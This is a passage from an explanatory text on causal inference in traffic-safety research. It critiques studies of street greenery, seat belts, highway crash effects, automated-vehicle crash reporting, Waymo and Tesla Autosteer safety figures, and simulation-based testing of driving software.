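τ̂(x) = Σ wᵢ(x) D̃ᵢỸᵢ / Σ wᵢ(x) D̃ᵢ²

where the weight of record i is the share of its influence in trees that place it in the same branch as x. The trees split the data where the effects differ most. Each tree uses separate records to choose the splits and to estimate the effects, so that chance differences do not count twice.

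### Good predictions do not make a good estimate

Researchers can measure how well the two component models predict, but high accuracy may be mistaken for support for the estimate. Fuhr and colleagues found that accuracy is useful for choosing between algorithms when the controls are right. With a true effect of 1 and 1,000 records, the flexible versions of double machine learning had median errors of about 1% to 3%.

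They then tested the methods on cases that violated the assumptions. With a hidden confounder, every method missed the true effect. When all the controls were colliders, the ranking of methods reversed, and those that adjusted most accurately had the largest errors. In the snow example without a weather column, the best possible models would predict a 50% chance of fast driving and a 5.2% chance of a severe outcome for every crash. Both predictions would be correct for the data available, and θ̂ would be zero.

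Predicting the treatment too well also causes a problem. If every driver slowed down in snow and none did in dry weather, the model for D would be perfect, every D̃ would be zero, and the ratio in step 4 would be 0/0. If one driver in a hundred were an exception, the effect could be estimated, but the standard error would be about four times as large as in the original table. The same problem arises when comparing automated and human driving wherever only one of the two operates.

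Comparing an estimate with the result of a randomized trial can reveal bias from a hidden confounder. In a 2022 evaluation described by Fuhr and colleagues, Gordon and colleagues applied double machine learning to advertising campaigns on Facebook and compared the estimates with experimental results. The estimates were closer to those results than a simple comparison of people who had and had not seen the advertisements, but they still did not match. Gordon and colleagues attributed the failure to targeting data that Facebook had not recorded.

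### Street greenery in southern Florida

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used these methods in *An Integrated Causal Inference Framework for Traffic Safety Modeling* to study whether greener streets have fewer crashes. They divided the urban parts of three counties around Miami into 1,042 squares, two kilometres on a side, and counted the crashes in each from 2021 to 2023. Software sorted the pixels of 228,352 Google Street View images into 18 categories, such as road, building and greenery. The treatment was the average share of greenery in a square's images.

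| Method | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | −13.52 | −19.34 to −7.69 |
| Causal forest | −8.94 | −17.84 to −0.05 |
| Double machine learning | −6.38 | −10.69 to −2.08 |

The effect is the change in crashes per square when greenery rises by one standard deviation, which is about four percentage points of the image. Sun and colleagues call this causal evidence for greening as a safety measure and recommend investing in dense urban centres, where the causal forest found the largest effects.

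It is unclear what intervention the estimate describes. The list of variables defines greenery as "terrain (grass/ greenery)", which may mean grass verges more than trees. The shares of an image taken up by each category also add up to 100%, so more greenery means less of something else. A city that widened a verge by narrowing the road might have fewer crashes because of the narrower road rather than the greenery.

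To choose the controls, Sun and colleagues kept the 17 variables most strongly correlated with crash counts, then used importance scores from XGBoost to narrow the list to ten. Both steps select variables that predict crashes, but a confounder must also affect greenery. A variable can also affect an outcome without being correlated with it, as speed did in the snow example. Sun and colleagues write that correlation suggests which features are "likely to lie on the causal pathway or act as confounders", but an estimate of greenery's total effect should control for confounders and not for variables on the causal pathway. The shares of cars and pedestrians could be either, since greener streets might attract walkers or discourage traffic.

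Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2021), in *Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection*, tested letting an algorithm choose the controls. They simulated 1,000 records with 100 candidate controls and a true effect of 1. Lasso, a regression method that drops weak predictors, selected candidates associated with the treatment or the outcome. The estimates were right on average when the ten relevant candidates were confounders. They averaged 0.88 when the ten were colliders, like the complaints about roads, and 0.47 when they were mediators that shared a hidden cause with the outcome. One such mediator among the 100 candidates was enough to cause an error of 13%.

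Automatic methods can easily select bad controls because these often correlate strongly with the treatment or the outcome. When Hünermund and colleagues added marital status, which they consider a probable bad control, to their analysis of American wage data, the estimated pay gap between men and women was on average 10.6% larger than in their benchmark regression. They call it circular to defend exchangeability by citing a long list of automatically chosen controls, because the selection method already assumes that every control is suitable. *Machine learning in policy evaluation* (2019) adds that choosing variables through tests not specified in advance can undermine later statistical inferences.

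The Florida estimate may still be right, and its ten variables are few enough to defend one by one. The larger problem is that the candidate variables were social indicators and image features, and did not include traffic volume or speed limit. Population and the share of cars in the images are rough substitutes. Busy squares have more crashes and probably less grass, so the missing traffic data could make greenery look protective.

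Averaging a variable over a whole area or street can also hide its effect. Davis (2006), in *A Case Control Study of Speed and Crash Risk*, used measured traffic to simulate pedestrians running into 25 residential streets. In the simulation, a car's speed helped determine whether it hit the pedestrian. But in a regression across the 25 streets, the coefficient for average speed was 0.005 with a standard error of 0.015, which would suggest that speed hardly matters.

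### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Sensitivity analysis replaces the claim that no confounder is missing with a calculation of how much damage one could do. In a linear model, leaving out a confounder U shifts the estimate by

bias = γ · δ

where γ is the change in the outcome per unit of U, and δ is the change in U that goes with a one-unit rise in the treatment, both with the controls held fixed.

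In the Florida study, suppose one standard deviation more traffic means 30 more crashes in a square. The effect of −6.38 would then disappear if one standard deviation more greenery went with 0.21 standard deviations less traffic. The figure of 30 is invented, but traffic counts from even a sample of squares would show whether such values are realistic. Hünermund and colleagues cite work that derives similar bounds for double machine learning.

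Sun and colleagues checked their estimate with four algorithms, which gave values between −5.12 and −7.43. Ten repetitions with new random splits gave stable results. These checks are good evidence that the estimate does not depend on the software, but every run used the same columns, so a missing confounder would have affected them all.

### Crashes as the treatment

*Inferring Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Crashes on Highway Traffic* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2024) studies 4,815 crashes on Interstate 5 in Washington State. The treatment is the crash, and the outcome is the speed of traffic afterwards. The results can help a traffic centre plan its response, but they don't show how to prevent crashes or injuries.

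They used a doubly robust method, which combines a model m of the outcome with a model e(X) of the probability of treatment, known as the propensity score. The estimated effect is the average over all records of

m(1, X) − m(0, X) + D · (Y − m(1, X)) / e(X) − (1 − D) · (Y − m(0, X)) / (1 − e(X))

The last two terms correct the outcome model's errors. Given exchangeability and overlap, the average is right in large samples if either of the two models is right.

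Rear-end crashes slowed traffic the most. At the site, speeds were down 15.9 mph after 10 minutes. The largest drop one mile upstream was 12.8 mph, after 15 minutes, and two miles upstream it was 8.1 mph, after 20 minutes. A queue growing backwards would produce this pattern. Crashes into objects slowed traffic at the site by up to 10.9 mph, but after 30 minutes the estimate was 3.6 mph.

Li and colleagues controlled for traffic conditions ten minutes before each crash, along with time and place. If a queue formed during those ten minutes and caused a rear-end crash, the estimated effect of the crash would include some of the slowdown that the queue would have caused anyway.

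Overlap is a more serious concern. The random forest that estimated the propensity score distinguished crash records from non-crash records with 97.0% accuracy for rear-end crashes and 99.4% for crashes into objects. Li and colleagues chose the forest for this accuracy, but such high accuracy suggests that few crash records had a comparable non-crash record. A non-crash record with a propensity score of 0.99 has its error multiplied by 100, so a handful of records can dominate the result. Crashes also probably can't be predicted this accurately from conditions ten minutes earlier. A possible explanation is that the non-crash records in the training data describe average conditions, while each crash record describes a single moment, so the forest may have learned to recognise averages.

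Li and colleagues chose controls by dropping variables that had low SHAP values for predicting speed both with and without a crash. This can remove variables that affect only the treatment, which is sensible, but it keeps any collider that predicts speed well. Before the selection, the estimated effect of a crash was nearly zero, which they reasonably took as a sign of failure because crashes plainly slow traffic. A researcher studying greenery does not already know the right answer and so cannot check an estimate this way.

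### Seat belts and the people who wear them

In *A Joint Econometric Analysis of Seat Belt Use and Crash-Related Injury Severity*, Eluru and Bhat (2007) tried to separate the effect of wearing a seat belt from the effect of driving style, using police records of 11,388 drivers in American crashes in 2003. Of the drivers not wearing a seat belt, 6.9% died, compared with 0.6% of those wearing one.

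Their joint model has an equation for belt use and another for injury:

s* = βx + η + ε

y* = αz − η + θs + ξ

The driver wears a belt (s = 1) if s* is above zero. A higher y* means a worse injury, and θ is the effect of the belt on y*. The recorded characteristics are x and z, and ε and ξ are separate noise terms. The shared term η stands for unrecorded caution, which makes belt use more likely and injuries milder.

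When Eluru and Bhat estimated the equations separately, θ was −1.39. In the joint model it was −0.75, and the belt's effect on the probability of a fatal injury was about half as large. They concluded that belts and the safer habits of people who wear them contribute about equally to survival. However, the joint estimate is imprecise, since its t-statistic of −1.88 implies a 95% interval from about −1.5 to just above zero.

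They give the correlation between the unrecorded influences on belt use and on injury as −0.46. They calculate this with the variances of ε and ξ set to 1, but the standard logistic distribution they specify has a variance of about 3.3. Using that variance would make the correlation about −0.21, which is still negative but weaker.

The data contain no measure of caution, so separating its effect from that of the variable being studied depends on the model's assumptions. Mannering and colleagues explain in their paper on the trade-off between prediction and causality that a joint model can separate the two because it assumes a particular distribution for the error terms. Here, the model assumes that η follows a bell curve and enters the two equations with equal and opposite weight. If most drivers are fairly careful and a small group is reckless, a bell curve is the wrong shape, and a different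 distribution could produce different estimates of the two effects from the same records.

Two problems could bias the estimate in opposite directions. Police often record unbelted survivors as belted, which makes belts look more effective than they are, so Eluru and Bhat advise caution. They also control for whether the driver was thrown from the vehicle. Preventing ejection is one of the main ways a belt saves lives, so this control removes part of the belt's effect from the estimate. Abay, Paleti and Bhat (2013) extended the joint approach to the belt use and injuries of both drivers in two-vehicle crashes.

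### Laws as natural experiments

In a natural experiment, something outside the control of the people under study changes the treatment. A new seat-belt law can serve as an instrument, a variable that changes belt use, affects injuries in no other way and shares no causes with them. The effect of the belt is then

[E(Y | Z = 1) − E(Y | Z = 0)] / [E(D | Z = 1) − E(D | Z = 0)]

where Z is 1 when the law is in force. Suppose a law raises belt use among drivers in crashes from 60% to 80%, and the share of severe crashes falls from 10% to 9%. The estimate is −1 / 0.2, or −5 percentage points. If the share also fell by 0.4 points in a neighbouring state with no new law and no change in belt use, only 0.6 points remain, and the estimate shrinks to −3. This second comparison, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that the two states would otherwise have followed the same trend. A crackdown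 on drink-driving in the year of the law would violate that assumption.

Eluru and Bhat summarise a 2003 study in which Cohen and Einav analysed deaths in each American state from 1983 to 1997, using belt laws as instruments for belt use. Cohen and Einav found that treating belt use as if it were unrelated to other causes of death substantially biased its estimated effect.

The formula gives the effect for drivers who buckle up because of the law, and these drivers may differ from those who still refuse. Dee found in telephone surveys from 1985 to 1993 that crash-prone people were less likely than others to wear belts after the laws passed. This could help explain why belt use rose sharply in those years while deaths fell only a little.

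A change in the law does not guarantee a clear answer either. Congress relaxed the national speed limit on rural freeways in the 1980s and repealed it in 1995. By 2006, as Davis notes, researchers had variously concluded that higher limits increased crashes, decreased them or had no effect.

### Before-after studies and regression to the mean

Highway departments usually choose sites for treatment because they have had many crashes. Some of these sites are dangerous, while others have had unusually many crashes by chance, and their counts would fall even without treatment. This fall is called regression to the mean, and a simple before-after comparison includes it in the estimated effect of the treatment.

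The Empirical Bayes method estimates how many crashes to expect without treatment. It combines the site's own count with a prediction μ for similar sites, based on features such as traffic and road type:

w = 1 / (1 + kμ)

expected = w · μ + (1 − w) · observed

The overdispersion parameter k measures how much similar sites differ in their true risk. An invented junction has 4 predicted crashes over three years and 10 observed, with k = 0.5. Chance contributes a variance of μ = 4 to the count, and real differences between sites contribute kμ² = 8. The prediction therefore gets a weight of 4/12, or 1/3, and the observed count gets 2/3, so the expected number of crashes is 4/3 + 20/3 = 8.

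If the department installs new signals and the junction has 8 crashes in the next three years, the simple comparison gives a 20% reduction, while the Empirical Bayes estimate is no effect. If the junction has 6 crashes, the simple comparison gives a 40% reduction and the Empirical Bayes estimate is 25%.

A purely predictive model is useful here because it only has to predict crashes at untreated sites, and nobody has to interpret its coefficients as effects. The correction does not account for other changes, though. If a new bypass took away a quarter of the junction's traffic, the expected number would be closer to 6, and 8 crashes would suggest that the signals had done harm. A single junction could not show whether the signals had helped or done harm, because chance alone could easily produce anything from 3 to 14 crashes when 8 are expected. Researchers therefore add up the observed and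 expected crashes over many treated sites.

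## Crash records of automated vehicles

Accident records for automated vehicles have an extra variable, whether software was driving. Engineers classify the software on a scale from SAE, an American standards body. At Level 2, driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed while a human supervises at all times. At Levels 3 to 5, an automated driving system does the whole driving task, usually within set conditions. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, and Waymo's driverless taxis operate at Level 4. Researchers have applied the same importance scores to these crashes as to police data, but the reporting rules for Level 2 differ from those for Levels 3 to 5, and both depend on the severity of the crash.

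### Who has to report a crash

Most American data come from reports required by the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021. Named manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes if the vehicle's automated system was engaged at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the reporting thresholds in effect since 16 June 2025.

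| What happened in the crash | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody died | Report in 5 days | Report in 5 days |
| Somebody went to hospital for treatment | Report in 5 days | Report in 5 days |
| A vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report in 5 days | Report in 5 days |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | Report in 5 days | Report in 5 days |
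| A tow truck removed any vehicle | No report | Report in 5 days |
| Damage above $1,000 | No report | Monthly report |
| Damage up to $1,000 | No report | Monthly report if the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved |

The records therefore include a driverless taxi that scrapes a bollard at walking pace, but they omit a car on driver assistance that hits a barrier and is towed away, unless that crash also meets one of the first four criteria.

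According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the previous version of the reporting requirements covered all crashes involving automated driving systems, and also covered tow-away crashes for Level 2. Level 2 crashes in the records may therefore look more severe after June 2025, even if the cars and drivers are the same, because many of the milder ones are no longer reported.

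A manufacturer with better telemetry can report more crashes simply because it detects more of them. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that publishes the data, explains that automated driving systems usually record and transmit a lot of information. But Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and a manufacturer without a remote data link may never hear of a crash. NHTSA warns against assuming that the reports are statistically representative. It also doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, so the reports alone can't give a crash rate.

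Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was within its intended operating conditions, and the written narrative. The first two are plausible confounders, and the third is often the best account of what happened.

California separately requires manufacturers testing automated vehicles there to file a form called OL 316 within ten days of any collision that causes damage, injury or death. *AVOID* (Zheng, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2023) combines 560 of these reports, dating back to 2014, with NHTSA's data and 52 crashes reported in the news. Driver assistance was engaged in 58% of the crashed vehicles and an automated driving system in 25%. In the other 17%, the automation was off.

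The news reports are a small and unusual part of the dataset, since 43.8% of the crashes they cover involved a death or an incapacitating injury. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to journalists' preference for severe crashes. The federal rule requires companies to report a crash if the system was engaged within 30 seconds of it, but Zheng and colleagues mistakenly write that companies must report within 30 seconds of the crash.

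State police files, the third source, are mainly useful for comparison because they cover crashes of ordinary human-driven cars. An officer at the roadside often can't tell whether driver assistance was on, so these files are a poor way to find Level 2 crashes.

### How a reporting rule can predict severity

Suppose companies A and B each have a driving system with 1,000 crashes, of which 50 are severe. Company A must report every crash. Company B must report all 50 severe crashes, but only 95 of the other 950 meet its reporting threshold.

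| System | Actual crashes | Actually severe | Reported crashes | Severe among those reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 5% | 1,000 | 50 (5%) |
| B | 1,000 | 5% | 145 | 50 (34%) |

If s is the true share of severe crashes and q is the share of non-severe crashes that get reported, the share in the database is

s / (s + q · (1 − s))

For system B, s is 0.05 and q is 0.1, which gives 34%. This is the same selection bias as in police data, but here it comes from a written rule that depends on the variable under study.

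A model trained on the 1,145 reports would correctly predict more severe outcomes for system B. With system type as its only feature, it would have an AUC of 0.70, higher than Le's model of British crashes achieved with all its features. Yet replacing every system B with system A would not prevent any severe injuries. Adding road type, weather and speed to the model would not solve this problem, because the same rule applies on every road and in all weather.

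An analyst can apply the stricter reporting threshold to both systems by discarding A's reports that B's company would not have had to file. In this example, that leaves 145 crashes for each system and the same 34%. The federal data allow this to the extent that the reports record airbags, injuries and the type of road user struck. This method cannot recover crashes that a manufacturer never heard about.

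### Operator type as the top predictor

*Deciphering the Crash Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Explainable AI* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,278 complete records from AVOID. It counts 15.3% of the crashes as severe, meaning that someone was seriously injured or killed. Its model, LightGBM, is a sequence of decision trees like Le's and reached an AUC of 0.797 and a recall of 62.5%. The top five predictors of severity by SHAP value were operator type, mileage, contact area, years since the crash and speed before the crash.

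Operator type is the category of person responsible for the vehicle. On the federal form, a consumer is someone who is using a commercially available system and is not working for a manufacturer. The other categories are a commercial or test operator inside the vehicle and an operator who could drive it remotely. In the sample, 77.8% of the operators were consumers, 19.4% were in-vehicle test operators and 2.8% were remote operators.

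Operator type, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a characteristic of the vehicle, is also a close proxy for the reporting rule. Consumers in these years were nearly all using driver assistance, for which companies had to report only the more serious crashes. Test operators mostly supervised automated driving systems, for which companies had to report even minor damage. Operator type could therefore rank high because of the rules, even if it had no effect on injuries.

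A rough calculation shows how large the distortion might be. In a separate sample of 1,477 crashes involving only automated driving systems, 2.2% caused a moderate or worse injury. If the test vehicles in AVOID had a similar share, about 19% of the consumer crashes must have been severe to give 15.3% overall. By the formula above, if only about 9% of non-severe consumer crashes were reported, a true severe share of 2.2% would appear as 19%. Some of the gap is probably real, since consumers use driver assistance on fast roads and test vehicles mostly drive in cities. But the ranking can't separate the effect of the system from the effects of the roads and the reporting rule.

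The variable "years since the crash" also partly reflects which reporting rule was in force. Before mid-2021 the official records in AVOID came from California's test programme, and afterwards the federal order added thousands of reports, many of them about consumer cars. Contact area, the part of the vehicle that was hit, describes the collision. It may help to explain an injury, but an engineer couldn't choose it beforehand.

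To check their results, Zhang and colleagues trained the model without the synthetic severe crashes they had added to balance the data, and the five top variables kept their order. They also found no significant differences in several variables, including injury severity, between the records they kept and those they dropped for missing values. However, the severity comparison cannot include crashes whose severity is missing, and Zheng and colleagues note that a large portion of the reports lack this information.

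To test how well the model predicts later crashes, they trained it on crashes before 2021, which they put at about 70% of the sample, and tested it on the rest. The AUC fell only slightly, to 0.781. But the 70% figure is hard to reconcile with the sample, because 77.8% of it is consumer crashes, and most of those come from federal reports that began in 2021.

Some of the other figures cannot be right. The study reports a recall of 0.625 and an F1 score of 0.860, but with that recall, even perfect precision would give an F1 score of only 0.77. The data summary puts 93.8% of the crashes in work zones and 5.9% in places with no unusual conditions, so the labels are probably swapped.

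The predicted probabilities are also poor. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. LightGBM scored 0.168, whereas predicting 15.3% for every crash would have scored 0.130. The training data was balanced to contain equal numbers of severe and non-severe crashes, which probably made the predicted probabilities of a severe crash far too high. This does not necessarily lower the AUC, but it makes the model unsuitable for estimating anyone's risk.

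The paper repeatedly says that its findings are associations, and it lists software versions and traffic density among the possible missing confounders. But its conclusion says that SHAP was adopted "to study the causality between crash results and vehicle factors". It also suggests that road authorities could limit the level of automation according to the environment. That advice needs evidence about what happens when the level changes, and a sample that pools crashes reported under two different rules does not provide it.

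### Other importance studies

An earlier study, *Analysis of Factors Affecting the Severity of Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020), used only Californian reports, so the difference between the two federal rules did not affect it. It covered 93 crashes from 2019, 18 of which caused injuries. The main predictors included the degree of vehicle damage, weather, location and collision type. Damage and injury both result from the force of the impact, like the repair bill in the earlier Shapley example, so a stiffer bumper that reduced the damage would not necessarily protect the people inside. With only 18 injury crashes, the order of the other variables could easily be due to chance.

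*Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses only crashes involving automated driving systems, so its sample can't be used to compare Level 2 with the higher levels. The federal file had 2,295 rows, but many were updates or duplicate reports. Merging them left 1,520 incidents, and further cleaning left 1,477 crashes. Of these, 90.45% had no reported injury, 7.38% had a minor one, and 32 crashes (2.17%) had a moderate, serious or fatal one.

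The model relied mostly on the other road user's movement and type to distinguish crashes without injuries from those with minor injuries. For crashes with moderate or worse injuries, the posted speed limit ranked first. The average predicted probability of such injuries was about 1.0% at limits up to 35 mph and 2.7% at 50 mph or more. This is physically plausible because faster crashes release more energy.

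The model is weak evidence for it, however. It misclassified every moderate or worse crash in the test data. The whole sample had only 32 such crashes, so each test set would have had about ten. Its overall accuracy was 87.4%, lower than the roughly 90% it would have reached by always answering "no injury". Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not reliably recognise severe injuries. They recommend evaluating low-speed city driving and faster roads separately, which makes sense regardless of the ranking.

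Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025) analyzed Level 2 and Level 4 crashes together in *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*. They cleaned federal records up to July 2024, which left 2,380 reports, and divided these into four clusters using K-means, an algorithm that groups similar records. Three clusters consisted mainly of Level 2 cars, many of them Teslas on highways, and in two of these the airbags usually opened. The fourth consisted mainly of Level 4 vehicles, which were typically moving slowly or standing still, often at intersections, and whose airbags did not open.

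The reporting rules produce part of this contrast. A deployed airbag was one of the few things that made a Level 2 crash reportable, while a Level 4 crash was reportable without any of them. The algorithm would therefore have found a difference in airbag deployment even if both systems had the same crashes.

They then searched each cluster for association rules of the form A → B. Two of the measures they used were

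confidence = P(B | A)

lift = P(A and B) / (P(A) · P(B))

A lift of 2 means that A and B occur together twice as often as they would if they were independent. The formula is symmetric, so A → B and B → A have the same lift, and the arrow does not indicate cause and effect. The search produced 9,165 rules. One of the strongest rules links the company Zoox's reports of crashes on dry roads to Toyota vehicles, with 100% confidence and a lift of 13.26. It probably reflects the cars that Zoox used for testing.

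Another rule links damage at the rear of the automated vehicle to Jaguars. Palit and colleagues conclude that automated driving systems in Jaguars are prone to rear-end collisions. But Waymo ran a large fleet of Jaguars, and the records don't show how many miles they drove. A fleet that drives more will have more crashes of every kind. In the same cluster, 40% of the vehicles had stopped before the crash. Palit and colleagues suggest this might be due to problems recognising the surroundings, but the vehicles could equally have been waiting at a red light when somebody ran into them.

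### Did Autosteer reduce crashes?

Determining whether automation makes crashes less frequent, rather than how severe the reported ones are, requires a measure of exposure, usually miles driven. NHTSA made an early attempt for Autosteer, the part of Tesla's Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. It opened an investigation after a driver using Autopilot died in Florida in 2016, and closed it in January 2017. NHTSA reported that the crash rate of Tesla cars had fallen by almost 40% after Autosteer was installed, from 1.3 to 0.8 airbag deployments per million miles.

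Comparing the same cars before and after Autosteer was installed keeps the model and, in most cases, the owner the same, but the driver's experience, the season, the roads and the rest of the software can still change. The figures also cover cars with Autosteer installed, whether or not it was on at the time of the crash, so at best they would show the effect of making the feature available.

Quality Control Systems, a statistical consultancy, sued for NHTSA's data and published a reanalysis in 2019, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*. The data covered 43,781 cars, but for most of them the mileage before or around the installation of Autosteer was incomplete. Missing miles from before the installation can inflate the earlier crash rate and make Autosteer appear to prevent crashes when it does not. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles before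 the installation and 10 million after it, with 10 crashes in each period. If 4 million of the earlier miles are missing, the rate appears to fall from 1.67 to 1.0 crashes per million miles, a drop of 40%, although the true rate was 1.0 in both periods.

Only 5,714 cars had complete mileage data. Among these, the rate of airbag deployments rose by 59% after Autosteer was installed, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. Tesla objected that the consultancy had discarded the data from 87% of the cars. NHTSA had already said in 2018 that its own comparison was cursory and did not assess Autosteer's effectiveness.

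Tesla's objection is partly fair, because cars with complete records may differ from the rest, and airbag deployments are rare enough for chance to matter. But including the other cars would bring back the problem of missing mileage data. The reanalysis is a good reason to reject the 40% figure. It doesn't show that Autosteer caused more crashes because, like the original analysis, it doesn't control for other differences between the two periods.

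### Matching crashes without counting miles

In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles, matching crashes that happened in similar circumstances. They concluded that vehicles with automated driving systems were less likely to crash than human-driven ones in most comparable scenarios. The exceptions were dawn or dusk, when they estimated the odds of a crash at 5.25 times those for human drivers, and turning, at 1.98 times.

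Matching makes the recorded circumstances of the crashes alike, but every case and every control is still a crash. In an ordinary case-control study of crash risk, the controls would be trips on which nothing happened. Without them, the odds ratio for dusk compares the mix of crashes in the two groups. If r is a crash rate per mile and m is the number of miles, for automated (A) and human (H) driving, then leaving the matching aside,

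odds ratio = [(r_A,dusk / r_H,dusk) / (r_A,other / r_H,other)] · [(m_A,dusk / m_A,other) / (m_H,dusk / m_H,other)]

The second bracket compares the share of driving that each group does at dusk. If automated vehicles did a larger share of their driving then, perhaps because of taxi demand or testing schedules, the odds ratio would rise without any change in how well they drive.

Even if the second bracket were 1, the first would not show which group is safer. Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles in any light, while an automated system has 2.6 at dusk and 0.5 in other light. The odds ratio is about 5.2, yet the system is safer than human drivers even at dusk. If the system's rates were ten times as high, the odds ratio would be the same, but the system would be more dangerous than human drivers in both conditions. The study can therefore suggest where automated driving is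 relatively weak, if exposure is similar, but it can't support the claim that automated vehicles crash less overall. Reporting also differs, because police files miss many of the minor crashes that operators of automated vehicles had to report.

### Waymo's crashes per mile

Waymo publishes its mileage, so its crash rates can be compared directly with those of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers driving without a human behind the wheel up to January 2025. Its data on Waymo's crashes come from the federal reports, and its human benchmark comes from state police files and mileage estimates.

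| Outcome | Reduction compared with the human benchmark |
|---|---|
| Crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse | 85% (95% interval 39% to 99%) |
| Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% (87% to 99%) |
| Injury crashes with pedestrians | 92% |
| Injury crashes with cyclists | 82% |

The benchmark covers the areas where Waymo operates, except freeways, because Waymo's service was then almost entirely on other roads. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. These choices hold place and road type roughly equal and account for exposure, which none of the importance studies could do.

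Differences in reporting are harder to remove. Waymo must report an alleged injury that sends somebody to hospital even if no police officer attends, while police files omit an estimated 32% of injury crashes. The benchmark for injury crashes corrects for this by raising the human figure. Without the correction, the 96% reduction at intersections would still be about 94%. The problem is much worse for minor damage. Comparing every scrape that Waymo reports with only the human crashes reported to the police would make Waymo look far more dangerous than it is.

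Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles with a human benchmark. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Waymo's cars are newer than average and have better brakes and other safety features, which could explain some of the difference, but the reductions were still 86% and 90% against human-driven cars from recent model years. Liability claims mostly concern crashes for which the insured party may be responsible, so they are less informative about crashes that other drivers cause.

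Waymo employees took part in both studies, so independent replication would be valuable. The benchmark also includes drunk, exhausted and very inexperienced drivers, so it is not always the right comparison. For a passenger choosing between a driverless taxi and an ordinary one, the relevant comparison is with a professional driver. Waymo can also choose when and where to operate, and suspending the service in bad weather would lower its crash rate without improving its driving. The existing adjustments do not remove all such differences. But a hidden difference would have to be very large to explain a reduction of 80% or 90%, and these comparisons are much better evidence of an effect than the odds ratios or the Autosteer figures.

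Deaths are too rare for 56.7 million miles to support a firm conclusion about them. Americans die in crashes at a rate of about 1.3 per 100 million miles, so average driving over that distance would involve fewer than one death. A fleet would have to drive about 230 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the national rate. City streets have fewer deaths per mile than rural roads, so a fair test there would take longer. Zheng and colleagues cite an estimate by Kalra and Paddock that proving reliability could take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Companies also keep changing their software, so the early miles may have been driven by a system that is no longer on the road.

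## Experiments on driving software in simulation

Engineers can rerun driving software after a crash, which nobody can do with a human driver. A simulator creates a virtual road with traffic and weather, sends artificial sensor data to the software, and moves a virtual car according to the software's commands. An analyst can change one input, leave the others alone, and see whether the car still crashes.

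Suppose a simulated car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 18 metres ahead. If the software reacts after half a second and then brakes at 7 m/s², the car needs 20.7 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h. When the analyst sets the speed to 40 km/h and runs the scene again, the car stops after 14.4 metres, before reaching the pedestrian.

Because the analyst chose the speed, nothing confounds its effect. If the simulator also repeats the same random numbers, two runs at different speeds differ only in the speed and its consequences. Comparing them then shows whether a different speed would have prevented this particular crash, which is a counterfactual question, the third rung of Pearl's ladder of causation.

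The analyst still has to decide what "leaving the others alone" means. Here the pedestrian steps out when the car is 18 metres away. If the pedestrian stepped out at a fixed time instead, a slower car would be further back and the lower speed would help more. Both experiments are reasonable, but they measure different effects.

### Using a causal graph to choose tests

*Causality-driven Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Guerriero and colleagues, University of Naples, 2024) describes tests of Pylot, a research driving system, in the CARLA simulator. Each test set 16 inputs, such as road type, weather, target speed and the presence of other vehicles. Pylot was tested against six safety requirements: stay near the lane centre, avoid vehicles, avoid pedestrians, avoid fixed objects, obey traffic rules, and reach the destination in time. High-fidelity simulation is slow. A test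 took about nine minutes, so a two-hour session allowed about a dozen.

Their method, CART, uses a causal graph to decide which tests are worth running.

1. Start with a database of completed tests.
2. Learn a graph that links the inputs to the outcomes, and fit an equation to each variable. The discovery algorithm, GFCI, combines FCI with a score-based search.
3. Take the six tests that came closest to violating the requirements, and choose one input to change in each. Half the time this is the input with the most arrows to the outcomes, and otherwise a random one.
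4. For every possible value of that input, use the equations to estimate E[outcome | do(input = value)], without running the simulator.
5. Run the most promising version of each test, add the results to the database, and return to step 2 until the time is up.

To compare possible tests, CART averages their closeness to failure,

Φ = (1/n) · Σ (1 − mⱼ)

where mⱼ is the safety margin on requirement j, scaled from 0 to 1. One version of the score counts only requirements that no test has violated yet, which favours finding new kinds of failure. The other counts all six, which favours finding as many failures as possible.

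Giamattei and colleagues compared CART with random testing and three search methods. MOSA and FITEST evolve new tests by altering and recombining old ones. SAMOTA also predicts results before running a test, but with ordinary machine learning models. They ran each method for 20 two-hour sessions with each version of the score, except random testing, which does not use a score.

| Method | Starting tests | Requirements violated (median, out of 6) | Violations per session (average) |
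|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 100 | 3 | 13.65 |
| CART | 39 | 2 | 10.95 |
| SAMOTA | 100 | 2 | 8.80 |
| SAMOTA | 39 | 2 | 9.45 |
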